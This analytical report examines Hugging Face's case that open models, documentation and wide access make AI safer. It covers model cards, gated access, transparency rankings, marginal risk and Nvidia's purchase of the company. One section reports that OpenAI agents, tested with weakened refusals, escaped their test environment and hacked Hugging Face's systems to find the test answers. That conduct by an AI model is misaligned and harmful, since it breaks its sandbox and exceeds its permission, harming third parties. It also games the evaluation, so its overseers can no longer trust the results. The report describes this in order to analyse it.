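# Hugging Face's case for open science as the route to safe, accountable AI

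## The company and its argument

Hugging Face is an American company that runs the most widely used website for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models and training datasets. Its leaders, mainly chief executive Clément Delangue and chief science officer Thomas Wolf, argue that AI is safer and more accountable when many people can inspect, document and run it themselves. They consider development inside a few closed laboratories more dangerous. This argument is the company's theory of change, its account of how its own actions should lead to safer, more accountable AI.

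### From chatbot to platform

Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded the company in 2016 and named it after an emoji, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*. Contrary Research lists Delangue as chief executive, Julien Chaumond as chief technology officer and Wolf as chief science officer. Delangue had worked in product and marketing at several startups. Chaumond was a computer engineer at France's economics ministry, and Wolf was a scientist turned patent lawyer who played in a band with Chaumond. According to Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a 2023 profile published by the company's investor Sequoia, the three came together through an online Stanford engineering course, for which Delangue and Chaumond had gathered a study group of about three dozen people.

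Their first product was a chatbot that they hoped would be more fun than Siri or Alexa, and its users exchanged more than a billion messages. The company began to move towards sharing models in late 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model, in a form that ran only on Google's own TensorFlow software. Within a week Hugging Face had a version working in PyTorch, another software framework, and gave it away on the code-sharing site GitHub. This made BERT usable for researchers who could not run the original. Much of the company's work since then has been similar, making other people's models easy to find, download and run.

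The Hub, the website that grew out of this, lets anyone publish or download models, datasets and demonstrations. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of download records from 2020 to 2025, describes it as the main global platform for sharing downloadable models since 2019. In September 2026 it had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to figures Nvidia gave when announcing that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The chipmaker still aims to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

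*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) found that about half of those models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

### How a free platform makes money

Hugging Face is a for-profit company, but it doesn't charge for downloading public models. In May 2026 Delangue told Turing Post that most of what the company does is free and that a small paid part, mostly for business customers, should eventually fund the rest. He spoke of profitability as still to come. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August the company was saying it was close to profitability.

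Hugging Face sells organisational subscriptions, computing power, bulk private storage and small robots. According to its *Team & Enterprise plans*, free accounts get public storage on a "best effort" basis, Team accounts get 12 terabytes plus one for each member, and Enterprise accounts get 200 terabytes or more. Computing is charged separately, based on usage, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Renting machines to run a model costs from $0.03 an hour for an ordinary processor to $80 an hour for a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models* (2026). Hugging Face says in *Pricing and Billing* that it adds no markup when users reach an outside provider's models through its site.

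These sales are growing fast from a small base. *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discussed annual recurring revenue above $100 million in July. The Next Web put the summer's figure at about $150 million and the staff at 250. The people who make the models get no share of this revenue. Eric Hartford, creator of a downloadable model called Dolphin, told Forlini that a dollar for every download would have made him rich.

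The company therefore gains when more people upload, adapt and run models, whoever made them, so it has a stake in its leaders' argument for openness. Its business doesn't depend entirely on openness, since it can also rent storage and computing to firms that publish nothing. But a law restricting the publication of models would hurt it more than almost anyone, which is relevant when weighing what its leaders say about safety.

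### Four meanings of "open"

In this report, a model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. Developers set the weights by training the model on data. How open a model is depends on which of its weights, code and training data outsiders can get.

People who use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, send requests to the vendor's service, often through an API (a channel by which one program queries another), and receive answers under the vendor's rules. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, objects that the vendor can raise prices, withdraw a model or alter it without telling anyone.

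An open-weights model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Hugging Face has run one on its own machines, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu. Users can test such a model at will, retrain it and keep it indefinitely, but they may know almost nothing about its training data.

Open source AI, in the strict sense, requires the developer to release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for someone else to study the model and rebuild it. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, qualifies because the institute publishes the model's training data and code along with the weights.

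Open science means sharing the methods, data, failures and intermediate results of research as well as the finished model. BigCode, a project that Hugging Face led with the software company ServiceNow to build a code-writing model, published a "governance card" describing how the project was run. A company can practise some open science without opening its best model. Delangue recommends that firms wanting to keep their main product private still publish a paper or part of a dataset, or release a small model.

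Hugging Face also recognises positions between fully open and fully closed. Delangue told TIME in 2023 that developers on the Hub could share a model with only some people, for instance for research. In evidence to the House of Lords that September, the company said that there was no unanimous agreement on what an open-source model is, and that it preferred to speak of a spectrum. It wrote that a fully closed model lacks outside expertise on its risks, while a fully open one helps research but could be misused. A hosted model, it said, can still produce disinformation but lets its maker gather feedback.

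In practice the company's leaders use "open" more loosely than that. Its March 2026 report groups OLMo with OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma as open options, although OpenAI and Google have not released the training data for theirs. This matters because evidence for one kind of openness is often used to defend another. When Delangue argues against restricting open source, his leading example is Google's publication of the transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT and most other language models. That was a major success for open science, but it offers little evidence about whether a company should release the weights of its most capable model.

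His metaphors also shift. In May 2026 he said that comparing open weights with a closed API was like comparing an engine with a car, because an API may have tools and several models behind it. The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports that by August he was comparing weights to steel, APIs to engines and parts, and apps to cars. He wanted regulators to crash-test the cars and leave the steel alone. The first comparison was about performance and the second about regulation, so he may see no conflict. But we expect more care from an engine maker than from a steel mill, so which one a developer of open weights resembles matters for policy.

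### The argument in five premises

Delangue and his colleagues have made their case in testimony, interviews and posts over several years, emphasizing different parts at different times. The five premises below are this report's reconstruction of that case, and Delangue might well phrase some of them differently.

The first premise is that outsiders who can inspect a model find faults that its maker misses or hides. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that "openness bolsters transparency and enables external scrutiny."

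The second premise is that documentation changes what developers do and leaves a record for review. The same testimony lists "creating a paper trail for review" among the goals of documentation, along with encouraging responsible development. The idea is that developers who have to write down a serious risk will be less inclined to continue in that direction. The main tool is the model card, which is published with a model and states its intended uses, training data, test results and limits.

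The third premise is that concentration of AI in a few hands is the greater danger, and that wide access reduces it. When TIME asked Delangue whether a few big players would be easier to control, he replied that the biggest risk was "power and understanding concentrated in the hands of a few". He said wider access creates counterpowers and helps regulators, who cannot regulate what they do not understand.

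The fourth premise is that the harm that open release adds is smaller than these gains and can be managed. Delangue granted in his testimony that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, and offered documentation, community moderation and gated access as safeguards. Gated access requires users to identify themselves or accept conditions before they download. In his Turing Post interview three years later, he relied more on the argument that with open release "defenders usually have a way to counter attackers".

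The fifth premise is that warnings of extinction push regulation towards rules that favour the largest labs. Delangue calls advertising a model by its dangers "doom marketing". In a Bloomberg interview, *Hugging Face CEO Weighs In on Anthropic AI Model's 'Dangerous' Label* (2026), he warned against extending "these constraints and regulations to the rest of the ecosystem", because startups and universities lack the legal staff of the big companies. The premise goes somewhat further than what he said there. He was talking about models that their makers call too dangerous to release, not about human extinction, and he thought it fair for the government to seek more transparency from the largest labs.

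If all five hold, openness, documentation and wide access make AI safer and more accountable than closed development would, and governments should be slow to restrict the publication of weights.

### How far the premises depend on one another

The five claims are logically separate, so a reader can accept some and reject others, even though the same people tend to assert them together. Some of the claims would support policies that Hugging Face does not want.

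Developers can document a model whether or not they release its weights. OpenAI could publish a thorough model card for a model that nobody outside the company can download, and a hobbyist can upload weights to the Hub with almost no description. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if every other premise were false. In that case it would justify requiring documentation from all developers, but it would not give any of them a reason to release weights. Delangue comes close to conceding this in his testimony, where he asks for such mechanisms in all AI systems "regardless of their level of openness".

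Premise 1 has a similar gap. Even if outside inspectors find faults that developers miss, a closed lab could let chosen auditors examine its model under contract, and the public would get much of the benefit without a public download. To justify release, the company has to add that labs will not grant such access voluntarily, that they will choose lenient auditors, or that a crowd of strangers finds things a small team cannot. Releasing the weights alone also doesn't open everything to inspection. According to the testimony, closed systems can conceal illegal and harmful data, but someone who downloads GLM 5.2 cannot read its training set either. Inspecting the data requires the stricter kinds of openness.

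Premise 3 claims both that concentrated control of AI is the worst danger and that wide access is the way to reduce it. The first claim could be right and the second wrong. Control may depend on chips, data centres and customers, in which case free weights would barely reduce it. In its own March report, the company observes that the gap in computing resources between the large closed developers and everyone else still limits what open development can do. Or perhaps wide access does reduce concentration, but competition law or publicly funded computing would do so with less risk. Neither possibility weakens premises 1 and 2.

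Premise 5 is about the effects of what people say, and it has the least bearing on whether openness is safe. A lab can profit from a correct warning. Even if every frightening announcement since 2019 had served somebody's commercial interest, that wouldn't settle whether publishing a given model's weights would help attackers more than defenders. The same reasoning applies to Hugging Face. The Next Web calls Delangue's case for leaving weights unregulated self-serving, which is fair, but his company's financial interest in premises 1 to 4 doesn't make them less likely to be true.

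The case for open release depends most heavily on premise 4, which compares the benefits of openness with the harm it adds. Any weakness in the other premises therefore weakens this one. If inspection, documentation and wider access yield little, even modest added harm outweighs them. If premise 4 is false, open release will do more harm than good even if the first three premises are true. The premise could also be true of one model and false of the next. Delangue likes to cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release and that almost everyone now considers harmless. He may be right about GPT-2, but a model that can find and exploit flaws in other people's software needs its own assessment. Its developer has to make that assessment before publishing the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

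## Documentation and outside access as means of accountability

Delangue made the case for documentation and outside inspection to the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023. He wrote that good documentation deters risky work, leaves a paper trail, and makes developers consider values and priorities they might otherwise overlook. He wanted it to cover datasets as well as models, and suggested it could name the project's funders.

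After conceding that full openness can attract malicious actors, he called Hugging Face's mix of documentation, gated access and community moderation "ethical openness". More recently, Hugging Face has used the phrase "responsible openness".

### What developers write in model cards

The developer uploads a model card as a text file, and the Hub shows it to anyone who opens the model's page. The usual sections cover uses, training, evaluation, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. Most readers are probably programmers choosing a model to build on. Auditors and regulators can read the card too, but no reviewer has to approve it before it appears.

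*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the Hub in October 2022, using keywords to detect which sections each model card contained. Only 32,111 of the models (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The figures were higher for the 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Developers most often left out the sections that a safety reviewer would most want to read, and the share of cards that included them was falling.

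The environmental impact section was the rarest, appearing in 2% of cards. About 85% of those sections contained standard text from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically. This supports Delangue's point that easy tools produce more documentation. It doesn't support his claim about deterrence, because a developer who never writes the text doesn't have to think about it.

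He also testified that the Hub had more than 250,000 model cards, which is hard to reconcile with the study. Liang and colleagues counted 145,306 repositories in March 2023, with or without cards. At the growth rate they measured, the Hub would have held slightly under 240,000 repositories by the day of the hearing. The 250,000 figure probably includes many pages with little or nothing on them.

In an experiment by the same team, a Hugging Face employee spent about 40 minutes each writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared downloads three weeks before and three weeks after with those of a control group of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29% (95% confidence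 interval 10.6% to 47.5%). At best, the experiment shows that a good card attracts users. It could not test whether documentation restrains developers, since someone else wrote these cards after the models were finished.

Those figures are four years old. A more recent check of 100 Hub cards, in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics, architecture and computing needs. About 60% covered uses the model was not intended for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain why the model produces its outputs. The technical sections were again the most complete. The sample was small and deliberately varied, so the higher figure for evaluation doesn't establish that coverage has risen over time. Model cards do provide a record, and a better one for popular models, but neither study tests whether writing one has ever led a developer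 to drop a dangerous project, which was the more ambitious half of premise 2.

### Gates and licences

A developer can gate a model by turning on a setting in its repository. Users then have to log in, and a form may ask for their name, employer or purpose. The developer can approve requests automatically or read each one. This gives the developer a list of who downloaded the model, which helps if something goes wrong, and the form discourages casual misuse. But people can lie on the form, and once they have the files, the developer no longer controls whether they copy them, alter them or upload them somewhere else without a gate.

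Repackaging is common on the Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes over 22% of recent downloads to three organisations that compress and adapt other people's models. Meta gates its Llama models, but a compressed copy of Llama 3.2 from another group was among the ten most downloaded models released between August 2024 and August 2025. Gated models made up only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025.

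A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) aims to cover copies of the model as well. The developer lets people use, modify and share the model on condition that they avoid the uses the licence forbids. Anyone who passes on the model, or a version they have retrained, must impose the same restrictions on the recipient. Delangue told the committee that such licences "can provide enforcement mechanisms for abiding by intended uses".

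In practice the licensor has to enforce the licence, which means learning about misuse on somebody else's private machine, identifying the user, showing that the output came from this model, and then suing, perhaps abroad. A company with a legal department will probably comply without any of this, but an anonymous fraudster will ignore the licence. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process sets them. If it doesn't, someone who obtained a copy without agreeing to the licence may have no legal obligation to the licensor.

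Developers have not widely adopted such terms either. Models with an acceptable-use policy in their licence, a broader group than RAIL, fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Models with no documented licence made up another 31.2% of downloads in 2025.

Gates and licences mostly restrain people who were already willing to identify themselves and follow rules. They are still useful, because much harm comes from careless users, and a clear list of forbidden uses may stop them. Neither does much against the malicious actors Delangue mentioned in the same testimony.

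### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was Hugging Face's largest experiment in open science. Over about a year from May 2021, more than a thousand researchers, most of them volunteers, built a language model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a publicly funded French supercomputer. Wolf launched the project together with managers from France's public computing centres. The organisers modelled it on particle physics, where many institutions share an instrument that none could afford alone.

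Wolf and his colleagues wanted researchers from many fields to take part while the team was still choosing the model's texts and languages, because outsiders who receive a finished model can look for its faults but can no longer influence those choices. BigScience released BLOOM's 176 billion parameters in July 2022, along with its training code and extensive documentation of its data, which covered 46 human languages.

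It also released the model under a RAIL licence, which forbids particular uses. Strictly speaking, that disqualifies BLOOM as open source, because the standard open source definition rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, one of the ten conditions listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The licence made Hugging Face's own showcase less open for the sake of safety, as ethical openness would suggest.

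Delangue cited BigScience as evidence that open projects comply better with the law. Stanford researchers had graded developers against the draft EU AI Act. By his account, BigScience was the only one to score above 75%, while AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic scored under 25%. EleutherAI, another open group, did best on disclosure. But many of the draft's requirements concerned disclosure, and a volunteer project with no product to protect can disclose freely.

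The low scorers on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades AI companies on what they make public, also changed. In the 2025 edition, AI21 Labs came third and Anthropic fourth out of thirteen. Of the two, only AI21 Labs publishes the weights of its flagship model.

### Whether open developers disclose more

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored those thirteen companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two people graded each indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest the result. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall reflects a stricter test, since the team made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

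Five of the companies published the weights of their flagship model and eight did not. The open companies scored higher on average, at 50 against 35, but IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) account for all of that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. The closed companies had the higher median, at 37 against 32.

For safety, it matters more what each group discloses. These are the shares of indicators that Wan and colleagues credited to six of the companies in four areas:

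| Company | Flagship weights | Training data properties | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | open | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | open | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | open | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | open | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | closed | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | closed | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each scored 20% on training data, solely for disclosing its size. The two closed labs disclosed far more than these three about risks and the measures taken against them. IBM's results show that a company can publish its weights and document them thoroughly, but the other three companies published weights without doing so. It is reasonable to suspect that publishing weights sometimes serves as a substitute for documentation.

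Delangue can fairly reply that the index measures what companies choose to disclose, while open weights let outsiders examine a model without relying on those disclosures. NIST, the US standards agency, has evaluated DeepSeek's models, and anyone with enough computing power can do the same without the company's permission. Such outside testing matters more because, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. A low score for DeepSeek therefore understates how much the public can find out about its models' behaviour, though it is a better guide to how little anyone knows about their data.

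### What outsiders can learn from weights alone

Delangue's example of safety research that depended on openness was work on watermarking at the University of Maryland. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a detector can find. The researchers used OPT, Meta's language model, whose weights they could download. That mattered because their method changes the probability of each possible next word, and vendors' services seldom let customers do that freely.

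This is good evidence that open weights help outsiders build safeguards, although premise 1 is about finding faults. The watermark also works worst on open models, because anyone running the weights on their own machine can leave it out.

An audit of C4, a large collection of filtered web pages first assembled at Google, fits the premise better. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) recounts that Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the collection in 2021 and found text from unexpected sources, questions from the tests used to grade models, and a filter that disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. The test questions were a serious fault because a model trained on them will look more capable than it is. But Dodge's team inspected a dataset, and someone with only the weights of a model trained on C4 could have observed odd behaviour without learning that a filter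 had caused it.

Researchers can recover some training text, including personal information, by prompting a model until it repeats passages it has memorised. They can't reliably tell from these fragments what else is in the data.

How much developers disclose about their data varies greatly with the kind of openness. Ul Islam and Zaman checked 41 model releases, or groups of releases, against 24 criteria for disclosing how a model was pretrained. The 27 open-weights entries met 5.19 criteria on average, and none met more than 10. The 14 entries with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.07, with BLOOM lowest at 14. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since access to code and data defined the second group. Still, only 5 of the 27 open-weights entries adequately described how the developer acquired its data, and none adequately broke the data down by subject.

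Later releases often disclosed less than their predecessors. Ul Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases within the same family and found that disclosure scores fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points to 3 over six releases. Meta named its data sources and their proportions for the first Llama and never gave an equivalent breakdown again. The criteria are strict, and a developer loses credit if it doesn't say that an earlier description still applies, so some of these scores may have fallen because of incomplete paperwork.

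*Economies of Open Intelligence*, which four Hugging Face employees co-wrote, reports that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fully documented models such as OLMo and Switzerland's Apertus still exist, but most people download other models.

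Premise 1 is therefore well supported for open data but only partly for open weights. Open weights let outsiders test a model's behaviour and build defences, which is an advantage over a closed service. Checking the training data requires access to the data itself, which most open releases now in use don't include.

### Who has to fix the fault

Even a perfect inspection only produces findings that someone must then act on, and neither a model card nor a downloadable model obliges the developer to do so. The developer may act out of conscience, because customers threaten to leave, or because a law requires it, but Hugging Face's argument about openness does not by itself provide any of these reasons.

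The Transparency Index is a fair test of what exposure can do on its own, since it puts pressure on companies only through a published ranking and requests to improve. This seemed to work in 2024, when every company that had been scored before published new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. A year later, the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Meta's score dropped 29 points and Mistral's 37, with no apparent penalty. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for such information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Disclosure seems to hold developers to account mainly when its readers can withhold money or permission.

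Outsiders who find a fault also need a way to report it. DeepSeek and Alibaba met none of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, while OpenAI met five. The indicators include a process for reporting flaws, a bug bounty and a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith.

When OpenAI fixes a fault in a model it hosts, every customer gets the fix at once, whether or not they want it, and has to take the company's word for what changed. Someone who runs their own copy of Alibaba's Qwen can retrain it without waiting for Alibaba, but Alibaba cannot update the copies that other people are already running.

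## Concentration of power: attackers, defenders and the sale to Nvidia

In 2023 Delangue mostly defended openness as a way to inspect models, but by 2026 he was talking more about power. In a post that June he called the concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, and on 23 September he took the argument to the United Nations Security Council, at a meeting convened by France. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he told the Council, as reported in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026).

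He used "asymmetry" to mean unequal access to such AI: attackers may have better tools than defenders, a few companies better tools than everyone else, and a few countries better tools than the rest. He also concluded from a cyberattack on his company in July that AI companies should disclose such incidents, that defenders need open tools, and that fear leads to poor decisions.

At the same meeting, Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, also named concentration of power as a major threat, but alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The wider list matters because publishing a model's weights might reduce concentration of power while making misuse easier.

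Delangue also uses a single word for several gaps, and one remedy may not close them all. If Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly known as Zhipu, publishes a strong model, people outside the big labs gain something they did not have. Those people include hospitals and the criminals who attack them, and the release could leave either group further ahead of the other. Premise 4 concerns whether open weights favour defenders, and premise 3 concerns whether they weaken dominant companies and countries.

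### The July 2026 intrusion

Delangue's main evidence about attackers and defenders is a break-in at Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find the answers to the test. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

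Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on the Hub. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests to measure their maximum capabilities.

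According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the attack wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands. The vendors' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Forlini, citing the company's later technical account, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

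The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from Z.ai, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours, rather than the days such work usually takes. Running the model in-house also kept the credentials and attack data inside the company.

### What one incident can show

The incident shows that safeguards written to stop attackers can hinder defenders instead. Hugging Face lost time to such rules, while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. Keeping the log away from outside vendors has a separate and perhaps more durable privacy benefit, since even a vendor that refused no requests would have received Hugging Face's credentials along with the log.

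Hugging Face credits AI-assisted monitoring with raising the alarm but doesn't say which model the monitoring used. It names GLM-5.2 only for the log analysis, a narrower role than Delangue's later summary, "we defended ourselves with AI", might suggest. Fast analysis helps a company find out what it has to repair, but the disclosure doesn't show that the intruder would have got further without an open model.

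In its July post, Hugging Face was careful to say that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, which follows from what happened. In September, Delangue made a much larger claim when he told the Security Council that the world needs open source AI "more than ever to defend itself". That claim holds only if defenders have no other good way to get such help and attackers gain less than defenders from the same models.

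Closed labs could instead vet defenders and relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI has such a programme and admitted Hugging Face to it after the intrusion. If Hugging Face had had similar access to the models it tried first, it might never have needed GLM-5.2.

Vetted access also has drawbacks. The lab decides who counts as a defender, and an applicant may have to wait when hours matter. If one of the best-known companies in AI was locked out when it needed access, a regional hospital or a ministry in a poor country is unlikely to be treated better. But such organisations may not have the staff or machines to run GLM-5.2 either. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a smaller model would be enough for organisations without a large server, and another replied that four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers, could run GLM-5.2.

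The attacker also came from a closed lab, which is awkward for both sides. Keeping the weights secret did not stop OpenAI's models from breaking into another company, which supports Delangue's complaint about safety work done in private. In a statement that OpenAI published with its own account of the incident, he said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

But OpenAI's models were dangerous partly because the company had made them less likely to refuse requests, and anyone who downloads an open-weights model can permanently change it in the same way. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. A developer could not have done this with a model whose weights were already on thousands of private machines.

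### Marginal risk

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it complies. The filters and account bans on a vendor's own service don't apply to a downloaded copy. CyberScoop (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models.

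That doesn't tell us how much harm the open models added. Marginal risk is the harm people can do with a newly released model beyond what they could already do with existing tools, such as search engines, older open models and closed services. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed it as the standard for this debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that existing research was mostly too limited to estimate it.

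Suppose that attackers manage 100 serious break-ins a year with existing tools, and would manage 110 with a new open model. The marginal harm is 10 break-ins, even if the attackers use the new model in all 110. If defenders use the same model to prevent 15 break-ins that they otherwise couldn't, the release has made everyone safer on balance. Premise 4 is a claim about this balance, so a story about one criminal or one defender using an open model can't settle it.

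Both sides can find some support in the British agency's findings. It said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. So the open models don't seem to have enabled new kinds of attack. But making attacks cheaper is a marginal harm when it brings many more of them on the many organisations that have neglected their security. Withholding weights would not have stopped all the attackers, because some used illicitly resold access.

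The same test applies to Hugging Face's own evidence. The benefit of GLM-5.2 in July was its advantage over the next best option, either slower human work or a hosted model under vetted access. That advantage was real, but smaller than the difference between having AI and having none. The company is also an unusual victim because it has its own computing clusters and a staff who work with models for a living.

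Delangue generally expects defenders to be able to counter attackers, but that depends on more than both sides having the same model. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to find and fix many weaknesses, then persuade people to install the fixes. Defenders have the advantage of seeing their own code and logs. Delangue told the Council that the AI systems his company used in July now help it fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Which side has the larger advantage probably varies between organisations, and a company that takes months to install a security update will gain little from any model.

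Policy based only on marginal risk can miss a large total increase, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. In the example above, ten successive releases could each add only 10 break-ins and together double the total, and each time the developer could truthfully say that its model added little. This is a reason to measure the cumulative effect as well, and to take particular care with the first open model to cross some threshold of ability, since it changes the baseline for later models.

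### Whether free weights disperse power

Even if open release is safe enough, it may do little to reduce the concentration of power. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) made this objection in the Nature paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that open models can offer transparency and can be reused and extended. But building a large model and serving it to many users still takes computing power, data and labour that a few companies control. Those companies can benefit from openness, because outsiders improve their models for free and get used to their tools.

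The objection is stronger against some forms of power than others. GLM-5.2 did give Hugging Face independence from its vendors. When Anthropic's models refused the work, Hugging Face could carry on without them, and Z.ai could not stop it. A firm that builds a product on downloaded weights has similar protection against a price rise or a withdrawn model. But it can't use the download to train the next generation. If the developers of open models stop publishing, their users will keep what they have and gradually fall behind.

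Downloads of open models have become somewhat less concentrated among a few developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025), the Hub study, found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI declined sharply as independent developers, community groups and Chinese companies gained. In the last year it covers, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads, slightly more than American developers. Longpre and colleagues warn that the success of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may be the start of a new consolidation.

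These figures show only who leads among downloadable models. They don't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude, so we can't use them to judge whether open models are taking power away from the closed labs. Downloads are also a crude measure, since one copy may sit unused while another serves a million customers.

The Chinese gains do bear on Delangue's gap between countries. Free weights from China let an American company avoid American vendors, and they could do the same for a government that neither country favours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that reliance on Chinese open models could turn into reliance on Chinese chips, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*. Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, but he agrees with Widder and colleagues that free models still need someone's hardware.

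### The sale to Nvidia

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Less than three weeks later, Delangue warned the Security Council about the gap between a few companies and everyone else. Nvidia is the most valuable company in the world and the leading supplier of AI chips. The sale is the hardest case for premise 3 because the owner of the main platform for open models has chosen to join one of the most powerful companies in the industry.

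Earlier in the year, before agreeing to the sale, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia. Yildirim recounts that it told the Financial Times it did not want a single dominant investor swaying its decisions. The newspaper put the company's value at $7 billion at the time. Stanciuc calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026) that the agreed price is about 86 times annual revenue. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to EconoTimes. The shareholders include Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which had backed the company's last funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

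Huang promised in the announcement that the platform would stay open to models from every developer, and that users could keep choosing their own software, cloud provider and chips. Nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build on Hugging Face or deploy through it. By Huang's account, Delangue approached him while considering the company's future, believing Nvidia would be a good home for the company, its community and open models. Huang also offered Nvidia's engineers and infrastructure to improve the platform's reliability, safety and model evaluation. An S&P Global analyst quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) thought Hugging Face probably needed "deeper pockets" to grow.

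A better argument for the sale than money is that Nvidia profits when many organisations run their own models, because most of them do so on its chips. The biggest closed labs can design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) that supporting open models helps Nvidia avoid depending on a few very large customers. Huang and Hugging Face were already allies in July, when both signed an open letter claiming that open models strengthen competition by preventing a few firms from controlling the technology. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signatories, including Microsoft and Meta.

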